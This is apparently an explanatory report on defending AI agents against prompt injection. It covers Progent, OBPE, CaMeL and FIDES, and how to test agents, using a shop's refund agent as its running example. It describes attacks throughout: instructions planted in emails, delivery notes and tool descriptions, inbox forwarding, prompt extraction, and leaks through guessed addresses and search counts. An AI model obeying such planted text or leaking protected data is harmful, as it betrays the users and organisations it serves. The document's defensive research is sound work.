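1. A model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first policy. It permits only a search for Alice's email.
2. The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service.
3. The policy model decides whether this kind of call might require a new policy, without seeing what the call returned. If so, a second query includes the result and proposes the change. Here it adds permission to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and post on Slack.
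4. A solver compares the two policies. The new one permits more, so it needs approval.
5. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`. The model proposes limiting Slack messages to that name. This only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
6. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the model falls for it and proposes permission to send email, the solver detects the wider policy and Progent asks for approval again. If the approver refuses, Progent blocks the call.

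Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* permits. Changing *P* to *P*′ counts as narrowing only if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), which means that *P* already permitted everything *P*′ permits. The solver checks this exactly by looking for a call that *P*′ permits and *P* blocks. Swapping one order for another therefore counts as widening. If a planted line led the model to replace order 882 with order 913, the policy would still permit a refund on only one order, but the solver would find that the refund on order 913 was newly permitted. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can shrink but not grow, a property the researchers call monotonic confinement.

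The May 2026 version reports the following results, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model:

| Benchmark | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | First policy kept throughout | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Every update accepted | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Careful human reviews the first policy and each widening | 0% |
| ASB | No defence | 70.3% |
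| ASB | Every update accepted | 3.9% |

Agent Security Bench (ASB) is another collection of prompt-injection tests. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both benchmarks.

The headline figures of 1.0% and 3.9% come from runs that approved every widening automatically, to imitate a careless user. Automatic approval removes the protection of monotonic confinement, so these figures measure how well GPT-4o writes policies. Rejecting every widening produced fewer successful attacks on AgentDojo than accepting them all. Only 6% of updates widened the policy, so a human reviewer would have had fairly little to do.

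A weaker policy model gives weaker protection. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which evaluates a rival system by the same team, also tested Progent with GPT-4o mini. Attacks succeeded 9.4% of the time on AgentDojo and 15.8% on ASB.

### Translating written policies into rules

Organisations also have written policies that apply to every task, and a model can translate these into rules. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) presents a pipeline that turns sentences such as "Nurses are allowed to read prescriptions" into Rego. A model extracts the parts of each sentence, including who may do what and under which conditions. Software checks those parts against a list of valid values, and the model then writes the rule. Finally, the pipeline compiles and tests the rule.

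The pipeline accepted 389 of 485 statements as clear policies, and 371 of the resulting rules compiled (95.3%). Of those, 98.9% correctly refused a test request, and 82.2% correctly allowed one. The refusal figure is weak evidence, because a rule that refuses everything would also pass. The pipeline also derives the tests from the same extracted parts as the rule, so if the model misses a condition during extraction, the tests will probably miss it too.

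The September 2026 successor, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), tests an improved pipeline against a single prompt given to the same model. A rule counted as correct if it compiled, passed a style check and passed both kinds of test. The pipeline produced correct rules for 50.3% of 372 statements, and the single prompt for 15.3%. Much of the gap arose because the single prompt produced code for only 77 statements, against 206 for the pipeline. On the 77 that both attempted, the pipeline got 90.9% right and the single prompt 74.0%.

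The researchers describe four typical errors in rules that a model writes directly:

- **A missing prohibition.** The model writes a default refusal but no active `deny` rule. "Never refund a disputed order" would then have no effect once another rule permitted the refund.
- **A dropped condition.** The model leaves out a phrase such as "for their team", so the rule covers everyone's records.
- **A role in place of a person.** "The assigned nurse" becomes any nurse.
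- **A missing default.** A request that matches no rule gets no answer, and some enforcement points treat that as permission.

Among the 77 shared statements, the single prompt handled three of eight prohibitions correctly and included two of five ownership conditions, while the pipeline handled seven of the prohibitions correctly and included all five conditions. The pipeline does this partly by searching the original sentence for phrases such as "their own" and sending the rule back if it has no matching condition. It does not yet check for phrases like "during business hours" in this way.

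These samples are small, and a rule can pass every test and still differ from what its author intended. The shop can have someone read each translated rule before it goes live because it has only a handful of rules and they rarely change, but nobody has time to review a new policy for every ticket.

### Can a misled model write its own limits?

If a model writes the policy for each task, one unreliable model sets the limits on another, or even on itself. Enforcing the policy in code doesn't remove this problem, because code enforces a bad rule just as strictly as a good one. Li and colleagues note that attackers can target a policy mechanism that depends on untrusted input.

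One defence is to write the policy before the model reads anything untrusted. Progent writes its first policy this way, and PAuth's services translate the task without access to outside data. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents in which a model predicts what permissions a task will need. CapScope turns that prediction into a ceiling on permissions before any project text or tool result is available. An agent that hands work to another agent can pass on only permissions below that ceiling.

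This keeps planted tickets and emails away from the policy model, but it doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes like the ones Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found. The model still reads the tools' descriptions, and Zhu and colleagues cite an attack that manipulates them, so an early policy is safe only if the tools come from a trusted source.

Fixing the policy at the start of a task also blocks a lot of legitimate work, because an agent often learns what it needs only partway through. When Li and colleagues tested a fixed policy on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, successful attacks fell from 30.7% to 2.1%, but task completion without an attack also fell, from 63.6% to 43.2%. Completion dropped sharply for tasks of three or more steps. Letting the policy change during the task raised completion to 58.5% and successful attacks to 5.4%.

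DRIFT, the system Li and colleagues built, lets the agent depart from its plan to read something. If the agent tries to change data or contact someone, a model checks whether the action fits the user's request, which brings back the circularity of using a model to restrict a model. Allowing every read would also be too permissive for the shop, where reading another customer's order is already a breach.

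Progent lets the policy change automatically only when the change narrows it, so a misled model can't add permissions by itself. Three gaps remain. The first policy may already be too wide, and nothing forces the model to narrow it. An attacker could also sabotage a task through narrowing, for instance by persuading the model to remove a permission that the agent still needs. And when a task does need more permissions, someone has to tell a legitimate request from a planted one. In Progent's example, both arrive in emails. People are often poor at such checks, as Anthropic's test of human approvers showed.

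A maximum set of permissions written by people limits the damage from all of these mistakes. Noyan proposes one for each role, along with a list of forbidden combinations. Progent has fixed "generic policies" that apply to every task. It checks these first and uses the task's policy only if none of them matches. A fixed rule that forbids refunds above $100 therefore sets a limit that the task's policy can't override. But a fixed rule that *allows* refunds up to $100 would permit the $100 refund on order 895 even if the task's policy forbade it. And if no fixed rule matches a call, the task's policy can allow it. It is safer to require both policies to permit each call.

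The model still decides what to permit below the ceiling. If the shop's ceiling is $100 on any of the customer's own orders, a misled model could write a policy that permits everything the ceiling allows. The shop would be no worse off than with a fixed role, but it would gain nothing from having a policy written for that ticket.

### What the shop should do

The shop doesn't need a model to write policies for refund tickets, because the tickets are all alike and the shop's records contain every value the template needs. It should add the condition on the order and keep the existing rules as the upper limit on what the agent may do.

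Deciding how narrow to make the template is harder. If the customer picked order 882 by mistake and the kettle was in order 895, the agent needs to see both orders to work that out. The template should therefore let it read all of the customer's orders but refund only the selected one. If the agent finds that the complaint concerns a different order, the gateway should refuse the refund and pass the ticket to a member of staff. The customer's message alone can't change the order number in the ticket system, but the staff member can correct it there.

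The shop should also track how often this happens. Iyer and Suresh Babu measure an "over-block rate", the share of tasks that fail because the agent never got a tool it needed and could properly have used. The shop could count the tickets on which staff approve what the gateway refused. If there are many, the template is too narrow or the order form is confusing.

Model-written policies make more sense for one-off requests from staff. An employee might ask the agent to find every returned kettle from one batch and email a summary to the warehouse. No template covers this, but the employee has authority over the task. A model could draft a policy from the request before the agent reads any customer messages, and the employee could approve it. The gateway would still apply a ceiling for staff requests, which might allow the agent to read orders and email colleagues but not issue refunds.

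## Limiting what a permitted call sends and returns

Suppose the support agent is working on customer 17's ticket and calls `get_order` for order 882. The policy permits the call, and the database returns the whole record, including the item, the price, a delivery note the customer typed at checkout, and a staff note that reads "third claim this year, possible fraud". Both notes enter the model's context. The policy also permits the agent to email customer 17, and the agent sends an email that mentions that staff suspect fraud.

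The shop's recipient rule doesn't stop this email, because it went to the right address. Nobody attacked the agent here, but the delivery note could have made things worse. A customer can type a planted instruction there, and the agent will receive it from the shop's own database. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, borrow the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages outside. An agent with all three can leak data while following its task. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email, where a planted instruction can still get sensitive data out in a plausible message.

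The gateway therefore has to control what permitted calls contain, in both directions.

### Changing the request or the response

| Method | Example at the shop | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the query | Add "customer is 17" to a search before the database runs it | The database may combine the conditions wrongly |
| Filter records | Drop other customers' orders from the results | The agent may take what is left for the full list |
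| Remove fields | Return the item, price and status without the staff note | The agent may need the missing field |
| Mask text | Replace card numbers in the delivery note with a placeholder | A pattern misses numbers written in an unusual way |
| Cap an argument | Lower a $600 refund to $60 | The agent may tell the customer that $600 is on its way |
| Hold the call | Ask a manager about a $110 refund | The manager may approve without reading |

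Removing a field is more reliable than masking text, because the software only needs the field's name. However, this requires a list of the fields a tool returns, and most tools don't declare them. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers described their output. The shop wrote `get_order` itself, so its connector can list the fields.

Capping an argument changes what the agent asked for, and Millstone and colleagues want operators to show any such change to the person responsible. For refunds, the shop is better off refusing the call and giving the reason than capping the amount. Capping the number of records returned is less likely to mislead a customer.

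A model can also filter responses. *CommandSans* describes one trained to delete any instructions to an AI system in a tool's result, without having to decide whether they are malicious. It cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 34% to 3%. A filter like this could clean the delivery note, but it would leave the staff note unchanged, and it has the same weakness as any judging model.

### Two policies and a fixed order

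Millstone and colleagues at the software company Redpanda built Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), which combines these methods at the tool boundary. Redpanda runs a production version, and the researchers released a simpler prototype for testing.

OBPE has two tiers of policy. Whoever is responsible for the data writes the owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do with it. The agent's builder can add an agent policy, which can only narrow that limit. At the shop, the team that runs the order database would write the first and the support team the second. The rules are in Cedar, with extra lines that select a treatment:

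```cedar
@transform("allow_with_field_strip")
@field_group("order_basics")
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"get_order",
  resource is Order
)
when { resource.customer == principal.ticket_customer };
```

This permits the call but returns only the fields in a list called `order_basics`, which the connector's schema defines. A call passes through these stages:

1. The platform identifies the agent, which determines the agent policy. The connector turns the call into typed fields.
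2. The gate decides whether to permit, hold or deny the call. Only the owner policy can make a call eligible, and either policy can then hold or deny it.
3. If the call isn't denied, OBPE narrows the query, limits the number of records and removes any fields the agent may not write.
4. The backend runs a permitted call.
5. OBPE drops records that the agent may not see, then removes fields, then masks text.
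6. It cleans up the rest of the response, such as error messages, and passes the result to the agent.

In the fifth stage, a rule that keeps only customer 17's orders has to read the `customer` field, so OBPE must apply the rule before removing that field.

Several rules may match one call, and OBPE combines them into the loosest result that satisfies them all. In mathematics this is the greatest lower bound, or meet. Suppose both teams have rules about listing orders:

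| Part of the plan | Owner policy | Agent policy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Query | Customer is 17 | Placed in the last year | Both conditions |
| Maximum records | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Fields returned | Item, price, status, address | Item, price, status, phone | Item, price, status |

The meet of two restrictions, written *a* ∧ *b*, satisfies *a* ∧ *b* = *b* ∧ *a*, (*a* ∧ *b*) ∧ *c* = *a* ∧ (*b* ∧ *c*), and *a* ∧ *a* = *a*. The order of the rules, their grouping and any duplicates therefore don't affect the result. For example, the smallest of 100, 20 and 50 is 20 in any order.

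The meet is also never looser than either restriction, so *S* ∧ *A* ≤ *S* for any owner restriction *S* and agent restriction *A*. A carelessly or maliciously written agent policy can therefore make the agent less useful, but it can't give the agent anything the owner withheld. For example, the support team listed `phone`, but the agent doesn't get phone numbers because the owner's list leaves them out.

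Masking doesn't fit this scheme. One mask might show the last four digits of a card and another the first six, and neither reveals strictly less than the other. OBPE applies masks in a fixed order, so the result is repeatable, but an extra mask isn't guaranteed to hide more. The guarantee also excludes new `permit` rules in the owner policy, which are meant to grant access. It covers the plan but not the rows returned. If the database returns 20 orders at a time, a narrower query may return an order that was previously on the second page.

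The proofs rest on five assumptions:

- **Identity and routing.** The platform supplies the agent's identity separately from the call's arguments. Every request and response passes through OBPE, and the connector exposes every field that a rule needs.
- **Fixed inputs.** OBPE denies a call that no owner rule permits. The policies, schema, credential and trusted records stay the same while one compares two plans.
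- **Correct joining.** Adding a condition to a query really means "and". If the connector can't ensure this, it must deny the call.
- **Safe writes.** OBPE may drop a field from an update only if the backend then leaves the stored value alone. Each cap has a stated direction, so that software knows which values are stricter.
- **Held calls.** A held call sends nothing to the backend. If someone approves it, the approval covers only the exact call that OBPE stored.

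The third is easy to get wrong. If an agent searches for `status = 'returned' OR status = 'faulty'` and the connector appends `AND customer = 17` without brackets, the database returns every customer's returned orders.

### Holding a call for approval

The shop's policy refuses a full refund on a $110 kettle even if it arrived broken. With a hold, the owner policy could permit refunds up to the price of the order and send any above $100 to a manager for approval. The gateway would store the complete call and tell the agent only that it is pending. If the manager didn't answer by the deadline, the gateway would refuse the refund.

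The approval has to be tied to that stored call. If the manager approved only "the refund for this ticket", the agent could then submit a refund for a different amount or order. In Redpanda's production system, Millstone and colleagues tie each decision to a digest of the request, the person who made it and the version of the policy. The agent can't read or change the stored call, and only the first final decision counts. But the released prototype leaves parts of the request out of the stored copy and never forwards a held call, so its tests show only that a hold stops the call.

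A stored refund can also go out of date. For example, the customer might dispute the payment with the bank before the manager approves the refund. The gateway should therefore recheck the dispute status and the total refunded just before it sends an approved refund.

A manager who sees too many approval requests may stop reading them, so Millstone and colleagues recommend reviewing the policy when the number of held calls rises. A $100 threshold would work well if it held a few refunds a day, but if half the shop's kettles cost $110, it could hold more refunds than the manager will read.

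### The OBPE trial

Millstone and colleagues tested the prototype on 71 tasks with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work requests. They ran each task three times under each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 runs. The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which newer models have since overtaken.

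The main measure was *trace failure*, which software detected from the logs. A run had a trace failure if protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change reached the backend. A run was *safe and useful* if it had no trace failure, the agent used the expected tools, and a judging model found that the agent did the permitted work without revealing a protected fact.

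| Outcome | Minimal prompt | Six data rules in the prompt | Same rules plus OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change reached the backend | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

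With the rules in the prompt, the agents revealed much less protected data in their answers but still read nearly as much of it. On 20 of the tasks, an attacking model could rephrase its request for up to 15 turns. It caused a trace failure in 74.9% of completed runs with the prompt alone and in 0.9% with OBPE.

The drop from 57.6% to 0.2% is 57.4 percentage points, but the study's main estimate is 41.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.7 to 54.9. The two figures differ because they weight the tasks differently. The 71 tasks belong to 35 scenarios, of which 23 have a single task and the largest has 12. The raw percentages count every run equally, so scenarios with more tasks have more influence. The main estimate compares each task with and without OBPE, averages the differences within each scenario, and weights all scenarios equally.

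In a hypothetical trial with two scenarios, OBPE cuts the failure rate by 80 points across the 12 tasks in one scenario and changes nothing for the single task in the other. The raw reduction, averaged over tasks, is 12 × 80 / 13, or about 74 points, while the paired estimate, averaged over scenarios, is (80 + 0) / 2, or 40. In the real trial, OBPE reduced failures in 23 of the 34 scenarios with usable data and made no difference in the other 11. The paired estimate is the better guide to a new kind of task, because a dozen variations on one request are weak evidence about other requests.

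The fall in fulfilled tasks also needs careful interpretation. The policy was supposed to deny ten tasks and hold two, and the judge counted all 12 as unfulfilled. OBPE also changed the request or response in 54 tasks, and the agents fulfilled 71.7% of those. In the paired analysis, safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points, or by 19.1 when a second model judged the results. Many of the tasks that agents completed without OBPE involved a leak or a forbidden change.

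Only five tasks were meant to pass through untouched, too few to estimate how often OBPE blocks legitimate work. Even if it had let all five through, its false-denial rate could still be 45%, because a system with that rate would pass all five about one time in twenty. Repeating the tasks with more models wouldn't help much, because the five requests would be the same. The researchers also chose tasks where the policy should act, so the shop can't use the 60.9% to predict how OBPE would handle its ordinary tickets.

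Adding the protections one at a time to Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows what each contributed:

| Protections | No trace failure | Task fulfilled | Safe and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, narrowed queries and record filters | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Plus field removal | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Plus whole-field masking and write limits | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Plus pattern masking in text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

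With only the first layer, more than half of the runs still failed because a permitted record can contain a forbidden field. The last row is perfect because the patterns caught every credential in these tasks, but they may miss others. The researchers tried using a model to review the agent's messages instead. Trace failures stayed at 58.6% because the reviewer acted only after the agent had read the data or changed the backend.

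A defect in the simulated backend made it mishandle queries in 116 runs of the main comparison, after OBPE had joined the agent's conditions to the policy's. In 65 of these runs, the search became broader than it should have been, which breaks the assumption that the conditions are joined correctly. Leaving out all 116 runs lowers the estimate from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

The researchers' conformance tests, which check whether the released code behaves as the mathematical model requires, also missed the defect because they didn't include the backend's faulty route. They covered 25 requirements in 352 combinations and caught all 23 deliberate faults that changed the code's behaviour. Dropping and capping arguments worked only in artificial tests, because neither simulated system had declared which fields were safe to change.

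Two kinds of leak remained. In four of 1,065 runs with OBPE, the agent gave an exact email address that it had never received, sometimes while explaining why it wouldn't disclose it. It had guessed the address from a visible name and the organisation's usual format. In another run, the agent searched on a hidden field and learned about its contents from the number of matches. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts, refusing to count very small groups or limiting repeated searches, but they tested none of these.

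### Tracking where a value came from

OBPE can remove the staff note before the agent receives it. If the agent needs the note, OBPE can't detect whether a later email repeats it in other words. Information-flow control handles this by labelling data and keeping the labels attached as software copies or combines it.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) attach two labels to data. One records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and the other lists who may read it. Anything made from several pieces of data is untrusted if any piece is, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. At the shop, customer 17 and the staff may read the ticket and the order's price, while only staff may read the staff note. An email based on the ticket and the price can go to customer 17. If the email also draws on the note, only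 staff may read it, so software blocks it from going to the customer.

This is more precise than FORGE's email rule, because the label lists who may read the data. But once the agent has read the staff note, all its later emails get the staff-only label, since any of them may depend on the note. Once the agent has read the ticket, its decisions count as untrusted, so a rule that lets only trusted decisions move money would block every refund.

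CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, avoids this by keeping such data away from the model that makes the plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't see any untrusted data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result in a variable, labelled with its source and permitted readers.
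3. If a step requires reading text, the program passes the variable to a quarantined model that has no tools. The answer goes into another labelled variable.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a policy.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and send him the time of a meeting. A message planted in the chat can't add a step, because the program already exists, but it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The policy can block sending to that address by requiring a trusted recipient, but then it also blocks sending to Bob's real address, which came from the same chat.

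*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) makes a similar split but lets the plan develop as the agent works. Its system, PFI, gives a trusted agent the user's full permissions and replaces untrusted data in that agent's context with placeholders such as `#DATA0`. A second agent, whose credential gives it access to little or no private data, reads the actual text. PFI alerts the user before a placeholder goes into a privileged call or the final answer. It also asks the user before letting the trusted agent follow instructions in untrusted text, which the agent would need to do to install software from a web guide, for example.

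In tests with four models from 2024, attacks affected between 39% and 81% of AgentDojo tasks without PFI and none with it. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if PFI warned the user, so the latter result holds only if users heed the warnings. The agent with PFI raised 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked about every tool call. In the main comparison, PFI reduced task completion from 81% to 62%, mostly because the models misused the placeholders. The average task took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

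Reports conflict on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that no attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that it completed only 30% of ordinary tasks and used more than twice as many tokens as Progent. The choice of model may explain part of the gap, since CaMeL requires the model to write a whole program in advance, which is harder than choosing one call at a time.

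### Getting more work done under labels

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, hides data only when reading it would tighten the label on the agent's context. It also accounts for how much information an answer can convey. If the quarantined model may answer only yes or no, an attacker can influence one bit, and a policy might allow that much influence on a decision it would otherwise treat as untrusted. For refunds, the shop could use a fixed plan that takes the order and amount from trusted records and asks the quarantined model only whether the ticket describes a faulty item. A lying customer could still get the $60, but nothing written in the ticket could change the order or the amount.

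Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to labels. They set protected agents that couldn't ask anyone for approval against unprotected agents that could act as they liked. In practice, many agents ask a person before any consequential action. The researchers therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents finished without asking, using OpenAI's o3-mini:

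| Agent | Tasks finished without approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Asks only when the labels break a rule | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia tells the model about the labels and rules so that the model can take them into account when planning. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of answering ten questions. But if an attacker had added an eleventh task and the user didn't read that far, it would run too.

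Newer models work better under these restrictions. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied labels to browser agents using five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It assumed the worst case of prompt injection, in which the attacker can choose a model's output whenever the model reads untrusted text. No attack succeeded, and the agents completed between 67% and 86% of ordinary tasks. They needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, from a simulated user who never made a mistake. SPIDES also relies on website operators to label the parts of their pages, which few have reason to do yet.

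Labels can get lost when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent fetched data through the second agent and included it in a request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed instructions planted in the data and sent private information to an outsider. The researchers' remedy sends instructions and untrusted data separately and keeps the labels attached. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the remedy. The remedy reduced task completion, but by less in stronger models. The researchers ran CaMeL without policies on data, so these figures don't cover attacks that alter only a value, such as Bob's address.

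Because CaMeL writes its program first, software can also inspect the whole plan before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues use this to check rules about what must eventually happen, which a monitor that only blocks actions can't enforce. One such rule requires an agent to resolve or escalate a security incident before it finishes. If some path through the program skips that step, the checker returns that path to the model, which tries to repair the plan. The checker assumes that loops can run any number of times, so it can reject safe plans. It also can't ensure that an attempted escalation succeeds.

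### Absence and influence

When OBPE removes the staff note from a response, it guarantees that the note's text does not appear in that response. The shop may want the stronger guarantee that the note does not influence anything the customer sees. Security researchers call this non-interference.

Costa and colleagues prove that their labelling method satisfies an intermediate property called explicit secrecy. Let *d* and *d*′ be two versions of the shop's data that differ only in secrets, and let *g* be the effect of the steps the agent took. Explicit secrecy requires *g*(*d*) and *g*(*d*′) to look the same to an outsider. Non-interference requires the same of run(*d*) and run(*d*′), where the agent starts again on each version and may choose different steps.

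Suppose the agent can see whether staff have flagged an account for fraud. If the account is flagged, the agent emails the customer "We are still looking into your claim", and otherwise "Your refund is on its way". Neither email contains any data from the flag, so each sequence of steps satisfies explicit secrecy. But a customer who knows both messages can tell whether their account is flagged, so the agent violates non-interference.

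Removing the flag before the agent sees it prevents this, as long as nothing else the agent receives depends on the flag. The leak through search counts broke that condition because the number of matches depended on the hidden field, even though the field itself never reached the agent. Even non-interference would have allowed the guessed email addresses, because changing a hidden address wouldn't have changed the guess. To prevent such guesses, the organisation would have to hide the names or stop using a predictable address format.

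Full non-interference would be too strict for most agents. Costa and colleagues point out that it would essentially block every call with a publicly visible effect after any call that might read a secret. The support agent could then read an order or email the customer, but could not email the customer after reading an order.

The shop can almost completely hide the few facts it most wants to protect. It should remove staff notes and fraud flags from `get_order`, and it shouldn't give the agent a search tool that can filter on them. The ticket system can send tickets from flagged accounts to staff before the agent starts. Those customers will probably wait longer for a reply, and some may guess that they have been flagged.

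## Why a list of test inputs cannot cover an agent

The shop now has a refund policy, a gateway to enforce it and a list of the order fields the agent may see. Before the agent handles real tickets, the shop should write some sample tickets, run the agent on each and check what it does. This will find faults, but however long the list of samples is, a clean result is weak evidence about tickets that aren't on it.

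### Why one test can stand for many

A unit test runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Suppose a function decides whether a refund is within an order's price:

```python
def within_price(amount, price):
    return amount <= price
```

Testing refunds of $59, $60 and $61 on a $60 order covers this function well. A refund of $12 on a $45 order takes the same path through the code as $59 on $60, so it gets the same answer. Testers use the term "equivalence class" for a group of inputs that a program treats the same way. Amounts equal to the price form their own class because they would reveal a mistake such as writing `<` instead of `<=`.

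The tester can rely on three tests only because they can read the code. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) describes a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would only perform a tiny fraction of those multiplications, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. A sample could miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none, and that a convincing argument for correctness has to be based on the mechanism's internal structure.

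### What is different about an agent

The support agent's input is a ticket, which can contain any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a ticket of 1,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible forms. Even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ made sense, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sensible tickets, and an attacker can send gibberish anyway. The number of possible replies from the model also grows so fast with length that nobody can add up the probability of every harmful one, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) note in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*.

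Testers could manage a huge number of inputs if they knew the classes, as they do for `within_price`. Nobody knows the classes for a model, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers and no line of code shows which tickets it treats alike. "My kettle arrived broken" and "The kettle was broken when it came" mean the same thing to a person, but a correct response to one doesn't guarantee a correct response to the other. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit* gives the example of a chatbot with one rule, never to reveal its instructions. Its developers had tested it against known attacks, but two days after launch a user got the instructions out with a variation that the tests didn't include.

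The same ticket can also produce different results on different runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so Yagubyan recommends that tests check tool calls instead of text. Differences in the arguments didn't predict failure, mostly because they were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. Differences in the arguments to `issue_refund` could matter more, because one of them is the amount.

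Developers can reduce the variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token, but setting it to zero doesn't always remove the variation. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way a server groups requests can still change the output. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. Repeating the same benchmark with the same settings changed the share of solved tasks by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the scores varied even at temperature zero.

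Some models vary less between runs than others. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports five runs on each of 20 questions at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.0 distinct action sequences per question, GPT-5 averaged 1.4 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. Faults are easier to reproduce in a consistent agent, but running one ticket many times doesn't show how the agent will handle other tickets.

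Each choice also depends on the earlier steps, because every tool result goes into the model's context. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then developed into different strategies. Ten calls to the shop's four tools can form 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, before counting arguments. If each call also named one of 1,000 records, there would be about 10³⁶ sequences. A test in which the agent reads one ticket and issues one refund doesn't show what it would do after reading five orders, one of which has an instruction planted in its delivery note.

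### Tests that replace the model

Developers often avoid variation in the model's output by replacing the model with a stand-in that returns prepared replies, a technique called mocking. In a test of the shop's host program, the stand-in might always propose a $60 refund on order 882. The test would check that the host reads the call correctly, sends it to the gateway and adds the confirmation to the context. Tests like this are fast, inexpensive and repeatable. But the stand-in proposes $60 whatever the ticket contains, so the test can't show whether the real model would propose $600.

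*Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, describes an agent that passes all its unit tests but, in use, runs a web search whenever someone types "Hello". The surrounding code works, but the model chooses the wrong tool.

The code around the model still needs testing. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used open-source agents and found that their existing tests ran, on average, only 44% of the lines that depend on a model's output. The paper's test generator found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, 88 of them previously unknown.

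Prepared replies can also bring a conversation to a chosen point where the real model takes over, as in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026). The shop could script the calls that read the ticket and the order, then let the model decide on the refund. This tests the model's choice, but only for one history, and one run could succeed by luck.

### What repeated runs can show

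To allow for chance variation between runs, Red Hat runs each query eight times and requires, for example, that the agent pick the right tool at least 85% of the time, so seven successes out of eight are enough to pass. If the runs are independent, an agent that is right 75% of the time would still pass about 37% of the time, while one that is right 90% of the time would fail about 19% of the time. This is good enough for Red Hat's purpose, which is to notice when an update has made an agent much worse, but it is no use for finding a rare fault.

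If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs will miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A shop that handles 1,000 tickets a day would then see the fault about once a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give the same warning in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* about models that behave well in a small trial and then answer billions of requests.

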